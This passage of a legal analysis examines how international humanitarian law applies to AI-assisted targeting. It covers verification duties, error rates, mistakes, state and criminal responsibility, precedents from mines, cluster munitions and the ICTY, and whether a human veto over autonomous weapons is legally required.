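- Lawyers and commanders decide which classes of people or objects are lawful targets.
- The army chooses a method for finding them: people, software or a combination.
- It selects the features by which the method will recognise them.
- The software classifies each person, and an operator confirms or rejects the result.
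- The army identifies and locates the person it means to strike.

Legal commentary has mostly illustrated verification with the first of these decisions, such as whether a certain bridge is a military objective. Wolf argues that verification is required for all of them, because a failure at any stage can kill a civilian. He imagines an army that carefully establishes that one factory is a lawful target, then orders its pilots to attack from too high to distinguish it from the civilian factories nearby. The care taken in selecting the target would be useless if the law did not also require care in the attack. The ICTY prosecutor's committee similarly wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and must also direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly.

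Israel and others have offered the defence that people verify the targets just as they would have without the software. Wolf agrees that the human check is essential and that the older precautions still apply. But an army that could have picked better features or a stricter threshold has not done everything feasible merely because an officer looked at the result.

The comparison is the weak point in Wolf's account. He says that the scale differs from the one used in proportionality assessments, but he doesn't say how many hours of delay are worth one life, and probably nobody can. The army that would bear the burden also does the weighing. The treaty's wording poses another difficulty, because a measure can be practicable even when its burden outweighs its benefit. A stricter reader could therefore say that the treaty requires some precautions that Wolf would let an army skip. On either reading,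 a commander who knows the error rate may decide that a check is too burdensome, but she can no longer say that she had no idea whether it would help anyone.

The second premise therefore needs rewording. Wolf interprets the law as requiring those who plan or decide on attacks to take every verification measure whose benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. This standard is less strict than "everything possible" but considerably stricter than "something reasonable".

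### How certain an attacker must be

Software that infers from phones and contacts that someone is a fighter can give only a probability. If any doubt triggered the presumption of civilian status, an army could hardly ever attack a fighter who wore no uniform. States have not accepted that result. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information.

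In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, an ICTY trial chamber asked whether someone in the attacker's position, with the attacker's information, could reasonably believe that the target was a combatant. Lubin, who has studied faulty intelligence in air strikes, likewise finds that tribunals and military manuals rely on a "reasonable commander" test.

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a fixed threshold of certainty. In their view, it fits neither the way armies choose targets nor the balance the law is meant to strike. They would accept more uncertainty for a valuable target and less for a minor one. This is a realistic description of how commanders think, but it gives a civilian who happens to resemble a senior commander less protection than one who resembles a foot soldier, although neither has done anything to warrant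 the difference.

In the worked examples, a strike based on the nomination alone fails any test of reasonable belief when there is a 52% chance that the person is a civilian. At 1.5%, Britain's formula and the Galić test would probably both allow it. At 9% or 14%, lawyers applying the same wording could reach opposite conclusions, and no court has settled the matter.

Much of the dispute over how certain an attacker must be doesn't need settling, because the duty to verify continues after the attacker reaches the required level of certainty. A commander who is 98% sure must wait if ten more minutes could make her 99.9% sure without any military disadvantage. The required level of certainty decides the outcome only when no feasible check remains.

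### Counting misidentification in the proportionality assessment

Suppose the commander is considering a strike on a nominated man at home with two relatives, and the strike would kill all three. An ordinary proportionality assessment counts two civilians against one fighter. If there is a 10% chance that the man is a civilian, the expected toll is 2.1 civilians and 0.9 fighters, or 2.3 civilians per fighter. If the chance is 52%, the expected toll is 2.52 civilians and 0.48 fighters, or more than five civilians per fighter.

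One argument against using those numbers in the proportionality assessment is that the treaty refers to incidental harm, and harm to the person she is aiming at isn't incidental. Doubts about him belong to verification. Weighing them under proportionality might even weaken his protection, because a large enough advantage could then seem to justify shooting at a probable civilian. The argument for using the numbers is that the rule concerns the harm an attacker expects, and she expects this harm. Schmitt and Schauss also oppose counting a harm or an advantage only once it is "certain enough".

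It seems clear that the advantage should be discounted, because killing a man who has a 48% chance of being a fighter is worth less than killing a known fighter. That adjustment alone raises the number of civilians per expected fighter in the second case from two to just over four. It is less clear whether the man himself should also be counted among the civilians. The safest approach is to treat the assessment as an additional test that a commander applies only after doing what she can to find out who he is.

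### Honest and reasonable mistakes

A mistake of fact is a false belief about the situation, such as the belief that an airliner is a bomber. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, whose 2020 essays Hathaway and Khan discuss, distinguishes between honest mistakes that are reasonable and those that are unreasonable. Unreasonable mistakes violate IHL because the duty to take feasible precautions includes a standard of reasonableness. Milanovic concludes that if the attacker followed all the rules on precautions and the belief was still wrong, a resulting civilian death does not in itself violate IHL.

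Milanovic illustrates this with two attacks from NATO's 1999 campaign. In one, a pilot fired a guided bomb at a railway bridge, a lawful target, without knowing that a train was about to cross it. The bomb hit the train. The pilot saw that the bridge was still standing, fired again, and hit the train a second time. The prosecutor's committee recommended no investigation, but its members disagreed about whether the second shot was reckless. In the other attack, an American crew relying on an outdated map destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, believing it was a Yugoslav military supply office. Milanovic thinks this mistake was honest but probably unreasonable, since there were plenty of ways to avoid it.

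The second bomb is the closer parallel to a known error rate. After the first hit, the pilot had new information and had to consider it when judging the next shot. A commander who has a test report is in a similar position before her first strike.

Not every mistake by a system with a known error rate is unreasonable. Suppose the commander knows that the software can mistake long tools for rifles at dusk. The software marks a man, she has an officer study him through the best camera available, and the officer sees a rifle. After the strike, it turns out to have been a hoe. She can defend her decision because she foresaw this type of error and took the precaution it called for. She would have no such defence if she had approved the same nomination in 20 seconds without a second look. Her knowledge of the error changes what she has to do before the strike, but it doesn't require her to guarantee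 the result.

Lawyers judge a commander on the information she had at the time. This principle is called the Rendulic rule, after a German general whom an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted on one charge for that reason. The error profile was part of the commander's information, so it is not hindsight to hold the report against her.

Just Security's *Iran Plane Downing* (2020) applies similar reasoning to a real mistake. In January 2020, hours after launching missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran and killed all 176 people aboard. Iranian authorities had apparently discussed closing the airspace and decided against it. The law doesn't explicitly require a state to close its airspace, but the decision showed that they knew civilian aircraft might be in danger. They could have routed flights away from military sites or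 improved the link between air defence and civilian controllers. Just Security concludes that the mistake violated IHL unless Iran can show what precautions it took. Milanovic also finds the mistake unreasonable, but he analyses it under human rights law because he doesn't think the downing was part of an armed conflict. Iran had no error rate for its missile crews, but its awareness of the kind of mistake they might make was enough.

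If an unreasonable mistake violates the law, ignorance is a poor excuse for an army that could have tested its system but didn't. The duty to gather information about targets would mean little if a state could escape it by not gathering information about the tool that selects them. So an army that could feasibly have measured its system's error rate is in much the same position as one that measured it and ignored the result. An army is in a better position if the enemy used a trick that no reasonable test would have revealed.

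### Whether a state is responsible without fault

A state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including acts involving AI, as Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) notes in a legal analysis of autonomous weapons. The state must make full reparation. The rules on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, don't generally require proof of a particular state of mind. But the state must have breached some rule, and that rule may itself contain a mental element.

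The principle of distinction can be read in two ways. On the first reading, it forbids any attack whose actual object is civilian, so a state breaches it even through a blameless mistake. On the second, it forbids only attacks that someone directs at civilians knowingly or unreasonably, so a blameless mistake is no breach and nobody owes reparation. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, finds modest support for the second reading. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but it did not find Eritrea responsible, because the evidence suggested neither an intention to target civilians nor other unlawful conduct. In 2017 the High Court in London described the principle as a ban on "intentional attacks against civilians", although the remark was arguably unnecessary to its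 decision. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions.

Some scholars defend the stricter reading by pointing out that the treaty mentions intent when it defines the crime of attacking civilians but not when it states the basic rule. States' compensation practice supports neither side. They often compensate victims of mistakes without admitting liability, but Pacholska notes that they do the same after obvious violations.

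Pacholska's own view is close to Milanovic's. She considers it defensible to say that an honest and reasonable mistake doesn't violate distinction. She tests this view on an invented case in which an automatic gun guards a base near the front. Villagers fleeing an attack run towards the base in the dark, carrying machetes for protection, and the system marks them as a threat. In one version, sentries look, wrongly confirm hostile intent, and the commander authorises fire. Assuming that nothing more was feasible, Pacholska finds no breach, and it makes no legal difference to her whether the false information came from software or from sentries. In the other version, the gun fires without anyone's confirmation. She finds that this breaches both precautions and distinction, and that the state is responsible because its commander chose to use such a weapon.

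The first version would be different if engineers had warned the commander in a test report that the gun mistakes fleeing farmers for attackers. A quick look by sentries who expected an assault might then no longer have been everything feasible, because she could have ordered them to look specifically for children or bundles of belongings. A state would also find it difficult to plead force majeure, the defence of an unforeseen event beyond its control. A state cannot use that defence if it has assumed the risk of the event, and fielding a weapon after reading about its errors looks very much like assuming the risk.

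The dispute over fault changes little for most known errors, because an army will usually have missed some feasible precaution, which is already a breach. The dispute matters for errors that remain after an army has done everything feasible. In Milanovic and Pacholska's view, the law leaves the victims of those errors to bear the loss. Crootof (2016) observes in *War Torts* that an autonomous weapon may sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She proposes making states liable for such serious violations without proof of fault. This would be fair to victims and give armies a reason to keep lowering their error rates, but it would be new law, and no state has adopted it.

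### When a known risk makes a person criminally liable

To prove that an unlawful strike was a war crime, a prosecutor must also prove the defendant's state of mind, and courts disagree about what is sufficient. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary, that word includes recklessness, the attitude of someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. The Galić chamber agreed, and excluded mere negligence. Hathaway and Khan find the same standard in later ICTY judgments and conclude that recklessness can suffice outside the International Criminal Court (ICC). Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, is more sceptical about that case law, including how far the later judgments applied the Galić test.

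The ICC's founding statute is stricter. It requires intent and knowledge, including awareness that an act's consequences "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under that standard, Hathaway and Khan explain, an honest belief that the target was military excludes guilt even if it was unreasonable. They argue that the standard reflects the court's role as a last resort for the gravest cases and is little guide to the law elsewhere.

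An officer who approves one nomination, knowing that one in ten is wrong, doesn't know that this man is a civilian, so the ICC's standard protects her. Under a recklessness standard, a prosecutor would have to show that she was aware of a substantial risk and accepted it. A one-in-ten risk may or may not be substantial. Her case would look worse if she had time to check and didn't bother. Alex Whiting, a lawyer whom Hathaway and Khan cite, describes the typical offender as a commander who had time to reflect but was indifferent to whether the targets were civilian.

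The general who approved the use of the whole list, by contrast, can be practically certain that some civilians will die as targets, because the list has thousands of names and a 10% error rate. A prosecutor could argue that this meets even the ICC's standard, since these deaths will occur in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that the crime consists of directing a particular attack at civilians, and that the general believed each attack was aimed at a fighter. Because courts examine attacks one at a time, the defence probably has the stronger argument at present.

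There is also a principled objection to widening liability. Jens Ohlin warns that if intent includes recklessness, every lawful attack with foreseen civilian casualties starts to look like an intentional attack on civilians. He would prefer states to create a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan think collateral damage is a distinct issue and the warning is misplaced. By contrast, Opinio Juris' *A Rejoinder to the Incidental Civilian Harm Debate Part II* (2026) argues that if a commander could escape liability merely because he did not desire civilian deaths, the ban on weapons that nobody can aim properly would lose its meaning, since anyone who used one could say the same.

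Prosecutions are rare. After an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 service members but charged nobody, because it considered the attack unintentional. Another drawback of a recklessness standard is that it punishes people only for risks they were aware of, so an officer who never asks for the test results is safer from prosecution than one who reads them. State responsibility doesn't reward such ignorance, which makes it the better basis for a duty to measure and prevent errors.

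### Duties that arise before any attack

Many of the decisions that determine how often a system errs are made in laboratories and procurement offices, long before anyone plans an attack. Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions obliges states to "respect and to ensure respect" for them in all circumstances. Hathaway and Khan infer that a state may have to take steps to prevent violations even when no individual could be punished for them. All 196 parties, including the United States and Israel, have accepted this article. However, the article refers to the Conventions, and the detailed rules on choosing targets are in the Protocol. For states outside the Protocol, the obligation can extend to those rules only through customary law.

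The duty to ensure respect for the law of war is usually thought to require due diligence, meaning that a state must make reasonable efforts to prevent a harm but need not succeed. In a 2007 case about preventing genocide, the International Court of Justice explained that a state had to use all means reasonably available to it, and that its duty began when it learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The court was interpreting a different treaty, but its reasoning fits an army that has a troubling test report, and also one that avoided commissioning a test.

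Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, applies the law of state responsibility to development and procurement. She argues for "compliance by design", under which a state is responsible if it fails to ensure that its AI systems are developed in line with its obligations and embed them. On this view, a ministry that buys targeting software without asking about its errors could be in breach before the software has selected anyone. Legal review under Article 36 applies at the same stage. The state would also have to stop the wrongful conduct and, where appropriate, offer guarantees that it will not happen again. For software, this could mean correcting the fault in every copy.

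Duties of this kind, however, set an aim and leave the means to the state. One army might reduce wrongful strikes by adding a reviewer, another by raising the threshold, and a third by using the software only against vehicles. If all three make reasonable efforts, due diligence doesn't favour one method over another, or require a veto or an explanation. A government that considers existing law sufficient can therefore accept Boutin's whole argument and still reject each of the three proposed duties.

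The verification rule is more demanding because it requires everything feasible, so an army that has taken one good precaution must still take the next if that is feasible too. But each precaution leaves fewer errors for the next one to catch, and the next one may be just as burdensome. In the town, a second reviewer might have hundreds of wrong names to catch. If a commander uses her software only against tanks in open desert, a second reviewer might save almost nobody, and the law would then probably not require one.

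## Earlier rules for mines, cluster munitions and inaccurate fire

The duty to take feasible precautions doesn't specify how many errors are too many. For a few older weapons, states and judges have tried to set a limit, sometimes a numerical one. Engineers knew that some mines would stay live after the fighting and that some bomblets would not explode on landing, and gunners knew roughly how far their shells strayed. The attempts to set limits have had mixed results, only some of which apply to software.

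### Mines that must switch themselves off

Armies can scatter anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery over ground they do not control and cannot fence. Many of these mines destroy themselves after a set time, but the mechanism sometimes fails. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), one of the agreements attached to the CCW, requires in its Technical Annex that manufacturers design and build the mines so that no more than 10% of those activated fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that makes it inert, for example when a battery runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

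If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may survive the first month and up to ten may still be live after four months. Designers can reach the stricter figure by adding a back-up to the self-destruct mechanism. If self-destruction fails in 10% of mines and the back-up fails in 1% of those, one mine in 1,000 remains live. This result depends on the two mechanisms failing independently. Independence is a risky assumption when an officer checks a system's output, because poor light may mislead both the officer and the system.

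The protocol prohibits the use of scattered anti-personnel mines that do not meet these limits, although a state could, on joining, defer compliance for up to nine years for mines it already had. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol sets no percentage and requires only an effective self-destruction or neutralisation mechanism and a back-up "to the extent feasible".

Most anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same figures, unless the army marks and fences the minefield, has soldiers monitor it, and clears it before leaving. States thus accepted supervision and the exclusion of civilians as a substitute for reliability. A comparable rule for AI would let an army use a system that exceeds an error limit, but only under constant watch and in places without civilians.

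Mines that meet the figures can still be used unlawfully, since the protocol separately bans indiscriminate use and requires all feasible precautions. The figures only limit how long a mine stays dangerous. While it is active, a mine that meets every requirement will explode under a child as readily as under a soldier. The closest equivalent for an autonomous weapon is a limit on how long it may search before it shuts down, which engineers could test in much the same way.

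In 1997, a year after states agreed on these percentages, many of them banned anti-personnel mines in the Mine Ban Treaty. The United States did not join, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rolled back the country's own restrictions on the mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026). In the memorandum ordering a new policy, the Defense Department, now called the Department of War (2025), promised to keep complying with existing legal obligations on landmines. For the United States, these include the limits of 10% and one in 1,000.

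### Prevention as a recommendation

A later CCW agreement, the United Nations' *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* (Protocol V), covers shells, bombs and other munitions that fail to explode. Its firmest duties apply after the failure, such as marking and clearing the affected land. Under Article 9, each party is only "encouraged to take generic preventive measures", which are described in an annex that states apply voluntarily.

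The annex is nevertheless a sensible programme for any product with a known failure rate. Manufacturers should test munitions by live fire under a range of conditions, or by another validated procedure. Armies should record when each batch was made, where it has been kept or moved, and its exposure to heat and damp. They should retest stockpiles periodically and shorten the expected shelf life if the results warrant it.

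An army could treat targeting software in the same way. It would record each version's training data, threshold and test locations, and give each test result an expiry date. But a state can do none of this for its shells without breaching Article 9. The United Nations (2011) documented a meeting where delegations from Belgium, Germany and France gave presentations on managing munitions, and an American consultant described testing. Such presentations are useful to engineers, but they give outsiders no way to insist on a test.

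### The 1% rule for cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of smaller bombs, called submunitions. Those that fail to explode, known as duds, can kill people years later. In 2008 the US Defense Department decided that from 2019 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left less than 1% of their submunitions unexploded, and it allowed no waivers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), the department reversed this policy in November 2017. Commanders may now use less reliable types in extreme situations, and the policy sets no date for replacing them. New purchases must meet the 1% standard or have "advanced features" that reduce the danger from duds.

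The department justified the change by citing new threats and years of underinvestment in replacements. An army can easily abandon a limit it set for itself when keeping it becomes expensive. Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) pointed out that the 2017 policy was still in force in March 2026, when the head of US Central Command condemned Iran for using an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition".

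The dud rate was also unclear. The Congressional Research Service notes that some manufacturers claim rates of 2% to 5%, while mine clearance specialists frequently report 10% to 30%. Submunitions can fail because they land in mud, catch in trees or are damaged as they scatter, and their age and the air temperature also affect the rate. In the first three weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, American and British forces used up to two million submunitions. If they used two million, the 1% standard would have left 20,000 unexploded, a 2% dud rate about 40,000 and a 30% rate about 600,000.

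Congress wrote a better version of the limit into its export restrictions. Since 2009 it has barred transfers of cluster munitions if more than 1% fail "across the range of intended operational environments". A manufacturer can't meet that standard with results from a dry, flat test range. But presidents can override the restriction. Basmaci and Chappell count at least seven waivers under President Biden for transfers to Ukraine in *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*.

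In September 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a new cluster shell, the XM1208, from an Israeli state-owned company under a contract worth up to $829.1 million. Five members of Congress asked Hegseth for the shell's dud rate and the testing conditions behind the figure (Jacobs and Houlahan 2026).

### A ban that needs no rate

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of cluster munitions, as the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) summarises it. The convention sets no permissible dud rate. Its exceptions depend on a weapon's design, including whether each submunition detects and engages a single target and has electronic devices to destroy or deactivate it.

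An inspector can check for such features on a workbench, without estimating how many submunitions will fail in a ploughed field. The disadvantage is that the rule also bans weapons that rarely fail but lack the required features. The ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people similarly defines the prohibited weapon by what it is built to attack, so nobody would have to agree on an error rate first.

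Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any party to the treaty since 2008. That is a good record, but the states that joined were probably the ones most willing to give up the weapon. The United States, Russia, China, Israel, India and Pakistan did not take part in the negotiations. Mines Action Canada lists 18 countries that still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to. None of them has joined the treaty. DanChurchAid, a Danish aid organisation, cites confirmed use in 2025 and early 2026 by Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine.

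Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the first by any party, became final in March 2025. Vanuatu has since joined, bringing the total to 112, but a July review paper acknowledges that fewer states are joining than before (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026). A ban avoids the problem of measurement, but it doesn't bind the armies that most want the weapon.

### Rockets fired at Zagreb

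Where no treaty set a figure, judges had to assess inaccuracy themselves. On 2 and 3 May 1995, Milan Martić, the president of a breakaway Serb region in Croatia, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb that killed seven people and injured 214. His lawyers argued that the city contained military targets, including the defence ministry and an airport.

In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2007), the trial chamber held that the presence of military targets in Zagreb was irrelevant because of the nature of the weapon, the M-87 Orkan. Each of these unguided rockets fired at the city carried 288 bomblets. The crews fired from 47 to 51 kilometres away, at the limit of the rocket's range, where the error is about 1,000 metres in any direction. A rocket aimed at a ministry could therefore release its bomblets anywhere over about three square kilometres of the city. The chamber found the Orkan "incapable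 of hitting specific targets" at that range and convicted Martić of attacking civilians, among many other crimes.

The judges in *Martić* did not say how accurate a rocket has to be. The Orkan's error of 1,000 metres was damning because so many people lived within that distance of any target in Zagreb. The Orkan is mainly used against soldiers and armoured vehicles, and firing it at a column in empty country might endanger no civilians, even with the same error. Judges who followed *Martić* could similarly condemn a targeting system's extreme error rate in a particular town without setting a limit for its use elsewhere.

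In reaching its conclusion about Martić's state of mind, the chamber also held that a court may infer a direct attack on civilians from the indiscriminate character of the weapon, and it stressed what he knew. By the second day, news coverage had shown everyone involved what the rockets did. A general who keeps using a system after reading very poor test results is in a partly comparable position. But Martić had threatened to strike Zagreb months earlier, and the chamber found that he wanted to retaliate against Croatia. A general who sincerely wants to hit only fighters is harder to convict by the same inference.

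*Martić* is also hard to apply to a targeting system because the error occurs at a different stage. The Orkan went astray after its crew had aimed it, whereas a guided bomb dropped on a man wrongly listed as a target goes where the crew sends it. A prosecutor would have to persuade judges that choosing targets from a list that is half wrong is as indiscriminate as firing a rocket that may land anywhere. The comparison is reasonable, but *Martić* doesn't establish it.

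### The 200-metre margin in *Gotovina*

The tribunal came closer to a numerical threshold in the case of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general whose forces shelled Knin and three other Serb-held towns in August 1995. To work out what his gunners had been aiming at, the trial chamber decided that any shell landing within 200 metres of a legitimate target had been aimed at it. It treated every impact farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack.

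No witness had proposed 200 metres. A Dutch artillery expert had said that a gun firing from 14.5 kilometres could miss by up to 55 metres because of internal causes, and by a further 18 to 60 metres because of each of several outside factors, such as wind. Gotovina's own artillery chief put the error at 70 to 75 metres in distance for a gun firing from 26 kilometres. A UN officer with artillery experience considered a first shot within 400 metres acceptable. The trial chamber applied the 200-metre figure to all four towns, although it found that the guns were up to eight kilometres farther from some than from others. It also applied the figure to rocket launchers that were less precise than the guns.

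The appeals chamber of the ICTY (2012) found that the trial judges had neither evidence nor stated reasons for the 200-metre margin of error. The appeal judges were unanimous on that point, according to the summary read out in court, but split three to two over its consequences. The majority held that without a reliable margin of error it could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target. It overturned the finding of unlawful shelling, and Gotovina went free.

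The dissenting judges complained that the majority had not replaced the figure it rejected. According to the news agency SENSE, Judge Pocar asked whether the right standard was 400 metres, 100 metres or zero. Judge Agius thought that the majority had in effect raised the margin without limit. The majority's caution is understandable in a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove its case, but the majority expressly took no position on what margin of error would be lawful. At the appeal hearing, the prosecution argued that some of the artillery was inherently indiscriminate in a town, but the judges declined to consider this because the prosecution had left it out of its written submissions.

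Under *Gotovina*, judges can therefore still use an error threshold, but they must base it on evidence about the particular weapon and the conditions of its use. Usually only the army has this evidence for a targeting system. If the army kept no records, judges in a criminal trial might have the kind of doubt that led to Gotovina's acquittal, which is a good reason to make testing and record-keeping separate legal duties.

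A large margin of error helped Gotovina but counted against Martić. The judges in *Gotovina* were inferring where the gunners had aimed, and the less accurate a gun is, the farther from its target a shell can land by honest mistake. In *Martić*, the question was whether anyone could have aimed the weapon at a particular target. Both lines of reasoning apply when an army blames a wrongful strike on its software's 10% error rate. The rate makes an honest mistake more believable, but it also makes the decision to rely on the software harder to defend.

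### Why a classifier is harder to regulate than a fuze

A dud rate is a physical property of a munition. Testers can estimate it for each batch by firing a sample and counting what fails to explode. The rate still varies with mud, trees and age, and the gap between the manufacturers' figures and those of clearance specialists is wider than the drop in Maven's success at identifying tanks when it snowed. Sensitivity to conditions is therefore not enough to rule out a numerical limit on AI errors. For software that recognises tanks or radars, a limit that holds across the intended environments might work fairly well.

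Limits are much harder to set for software that picks out people, because the share of wrong nominations depends on the base rate as well as on the software. Suppose a treaty allowed at most 10% of nominations to be wrong, and a system finds 90% of real targets. If one person in ten is a lawful target, the system can wrongly mark at most about 1.1% of protected people and still meet the limit. If one person in a hundred is a target, it can wrongly mark only about 0.1%. The same software could therefore be lawful in one town but not in another, and could become unlawful in a town if the fighters left. Limiting the false positive rate instead would avoid this, but a 1% limit would have allowed the list in the earlier example on which 52% of the names were wrong.

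An enemy also has far more influence over a classifier's error rate than over a shell's dud rate. Fighters can mislead a classifier by handing their phones to other people, but they have no comparable way to make more of the shells falling on them fail. A faulty fuze usually affects one bomblet or one batch, whereas every copy of a program has the same flaws, so copies running in ten towns can all make the same mistake on the same evening. Engineers can correct every copy with one update, but the update may introduce new errors, so tests of the old version are weak evidence of how the new one will perform.

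Perhaps the greatest difference is that outsiders can check the failure rate of cluster munitions more easily than the error rate of targeting software. Clearance teams who work for neither the manufacturer nor the army can find and count unexploded bomblets, and their counts cast doubt on the optimistic figures. A wrong nomination leaves no such object. To count one, an investigator has to know that the software nominated the man, which only the army's records show, and then establish whether he was a fighter. An error limit for targeting software would be nearly impossible to enforce unless it also gave someone outside the chain of command access to those records.

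Some of the older rules avoid these difficulties because they do not depend on a classification rate. A time limit after which an autonomous weapon shuts down is as easy to test as a mine's battery. A commander can confine a system to an area without civilians whatever its error rate, much as she can fence a minefield. A shelf life can also apply to test reports, if it depends on events as well as dates. If half the town flees, the test report on the commander's software expires that day, and her staff need to draw a new sample before she relies on the software again.

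## Whether the law requires a human who can stop an attack

A human veto, unlike a timer or a fence, works only if somebody has enough information, enough time and a way to reach the weapon. In battle, at least one of these is often missing. Lawyers disagree about whether existing law requires a veto anyway, partly because the word can mean four different powers.

### Four powers to stop an attack

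Approval means the system proposes a target and does not attack until a person agrees. Abort means a person halts a single engagement after it has begun, for example by steering a munition into an empty field. Deactivation means a person switches off the whole system, which prevents further attacks but may not stop a munition already in the air. Advance limits are restrictions a person sets on area, time and types of target before the system starts. They rule out whole groups of attacks but don't let anyone refuse a particular strike, so they are a veto only in a loose sense.

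| Power | When the link to the weapon fails | When the weapon must act within seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Impossible, so the weapon has to hold its fire | Usually impossible |
| Abort | Impossible | Possible only for someone already watching |
| Deactivation | Impossible from a distance, though a timer can replace it | Possible, but often too late for the current engagement |
| Advance limits | Still work | Still work |

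If a weapon loses the communications link to its operator, it stops attacking if it needs approval, but carries on without supervision if it can only be stopped by an abort command. An enemy may cause either result by jamming radio signals.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes setting advance limits more deliberately for systems that act faster than people can react. Devitt models the proposal on advance care directives, in which patients record the treatment they want in case they later can't decide. Commanders would study a system in simulations slowed to human speed, then record what it may do in an "advance control directive". This would give them time to think that they wouldn't have in battle. But unlike a patient's misjudgment of the future, which mostly harms the patient, a commander's harms people who never agreed to the directive.

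### The argument that existing law requires a veto

Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not lawful or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The ICRC considers the duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack to be customary law too. The duty seems to imply that attackers must keep some means of calling off an attack, since they could not comply without one.

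The words "becomes apparent" may leave a loophole, because a commander who launches a weapon and loses sight of it may never learn that a bus has replaced the tank. The ICRC's reading largely closes it by requiring attackers to keep collecting information until the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Choosing an autonomous weapon also doesn't excuse them from precautions that a different weapon would have allowed. If a remotely piloted drone could do the same job and let its pilot break off the attack, the law may require the army to use the drone.

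How long the duty to cancel an attack applies also depends on when the attack begins. In the ICRC's view, each engagement by an autonomous weapon is an attack that starts when a person activates the weapon, much as several rules on mines apply from the moment a soldier lays one. On this view, if a munition circles for hours, the attack lasts for hours and the duty to cancel it applies throughout. Others say the attack begins when the weapon selects a target, which may leave a second or two to cancel it.

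The other textual argument relies on Article 57(2)(a), which is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC reasons that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so only people can carry out their obligations. A machine may perform technical tasks, but a person has to judge whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's process is good enough for it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A sensor would record the same movements whatever his motive, but he keeps his protection from attack if he means to sell the weapons for his own gain and loses it during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy.

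This reasoning supports advance limits most strongly. A commander who doesn't know what her weapon will strike has to judge every possible strike when she activates it, and she can do that only if she has kept the possibilities few. The ICRC also says that designers need to build in ways to abort an attack and deactivate the weapon, but where that isn't possible it accepts a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism with a back-up. It doesn't derive a general duty to have a human approve each target. A weapon that waits for such approval is not autonomous by the ICRC's definition, so that duty would amount to a ban on autonomous weapons.

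### The argument that it doesn't

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, goes through Article 57 clause by clause and argues that it requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it.

Jensen reads "those who plan or decide" as a rule about who is responsible. When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, Switzerland and several others complained that the phrase might burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors, but most delegations wanted one provision for every situation, including close combat. Jensen therefore thinks the phrase covers everyone from the local commander to the high command, including whoever orders an autonomous weapon into battle. On his reading, it doesn't require any of them to examine each target.

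Jensen treats verification as a technical matter. If a machine can distinguish a tank from a tractor, he sees no legal obstacle to letting it do so, and if it can't, legal review should keep it out of use. The duties of constant care and of choosing the least harmful means apply to every technology. On proportionality, he relies on the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki's argument that the "reasonable military commander" standard could be adapted to machines. Jensen concedes that choosing the least dangerous of several equally useful targets inherently requires judgement, but thinks a review could test a machine's ability to do that too.

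He also accepts that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack. But the reason to cancel may come from outside the weapon or from its own sensors. Software that breaks off an attack when it detects a school bus would comply on this reading. Article 57(2)(b) doesn't specify who or what must cancel the attack.

Current practice gives Jensen some support. He borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot bombs a target he cannot see properly because of bad weather. The pilot has gathered no intelligence and done no legal analysis, and relies on his briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. Other people had judged the target earlier, in an office. A rule that focused only on the pilot would give the veto to the person with the least information. The research organisation CNA (2018) noted that many participants in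 the CCW talks saw human control over "the trigger pull" as a panacea.

Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of applying the law but should not be "an end in itself". Jensen agrees, and wants the law to demand the best possible application of its rules, even if that is better than a human could manage.

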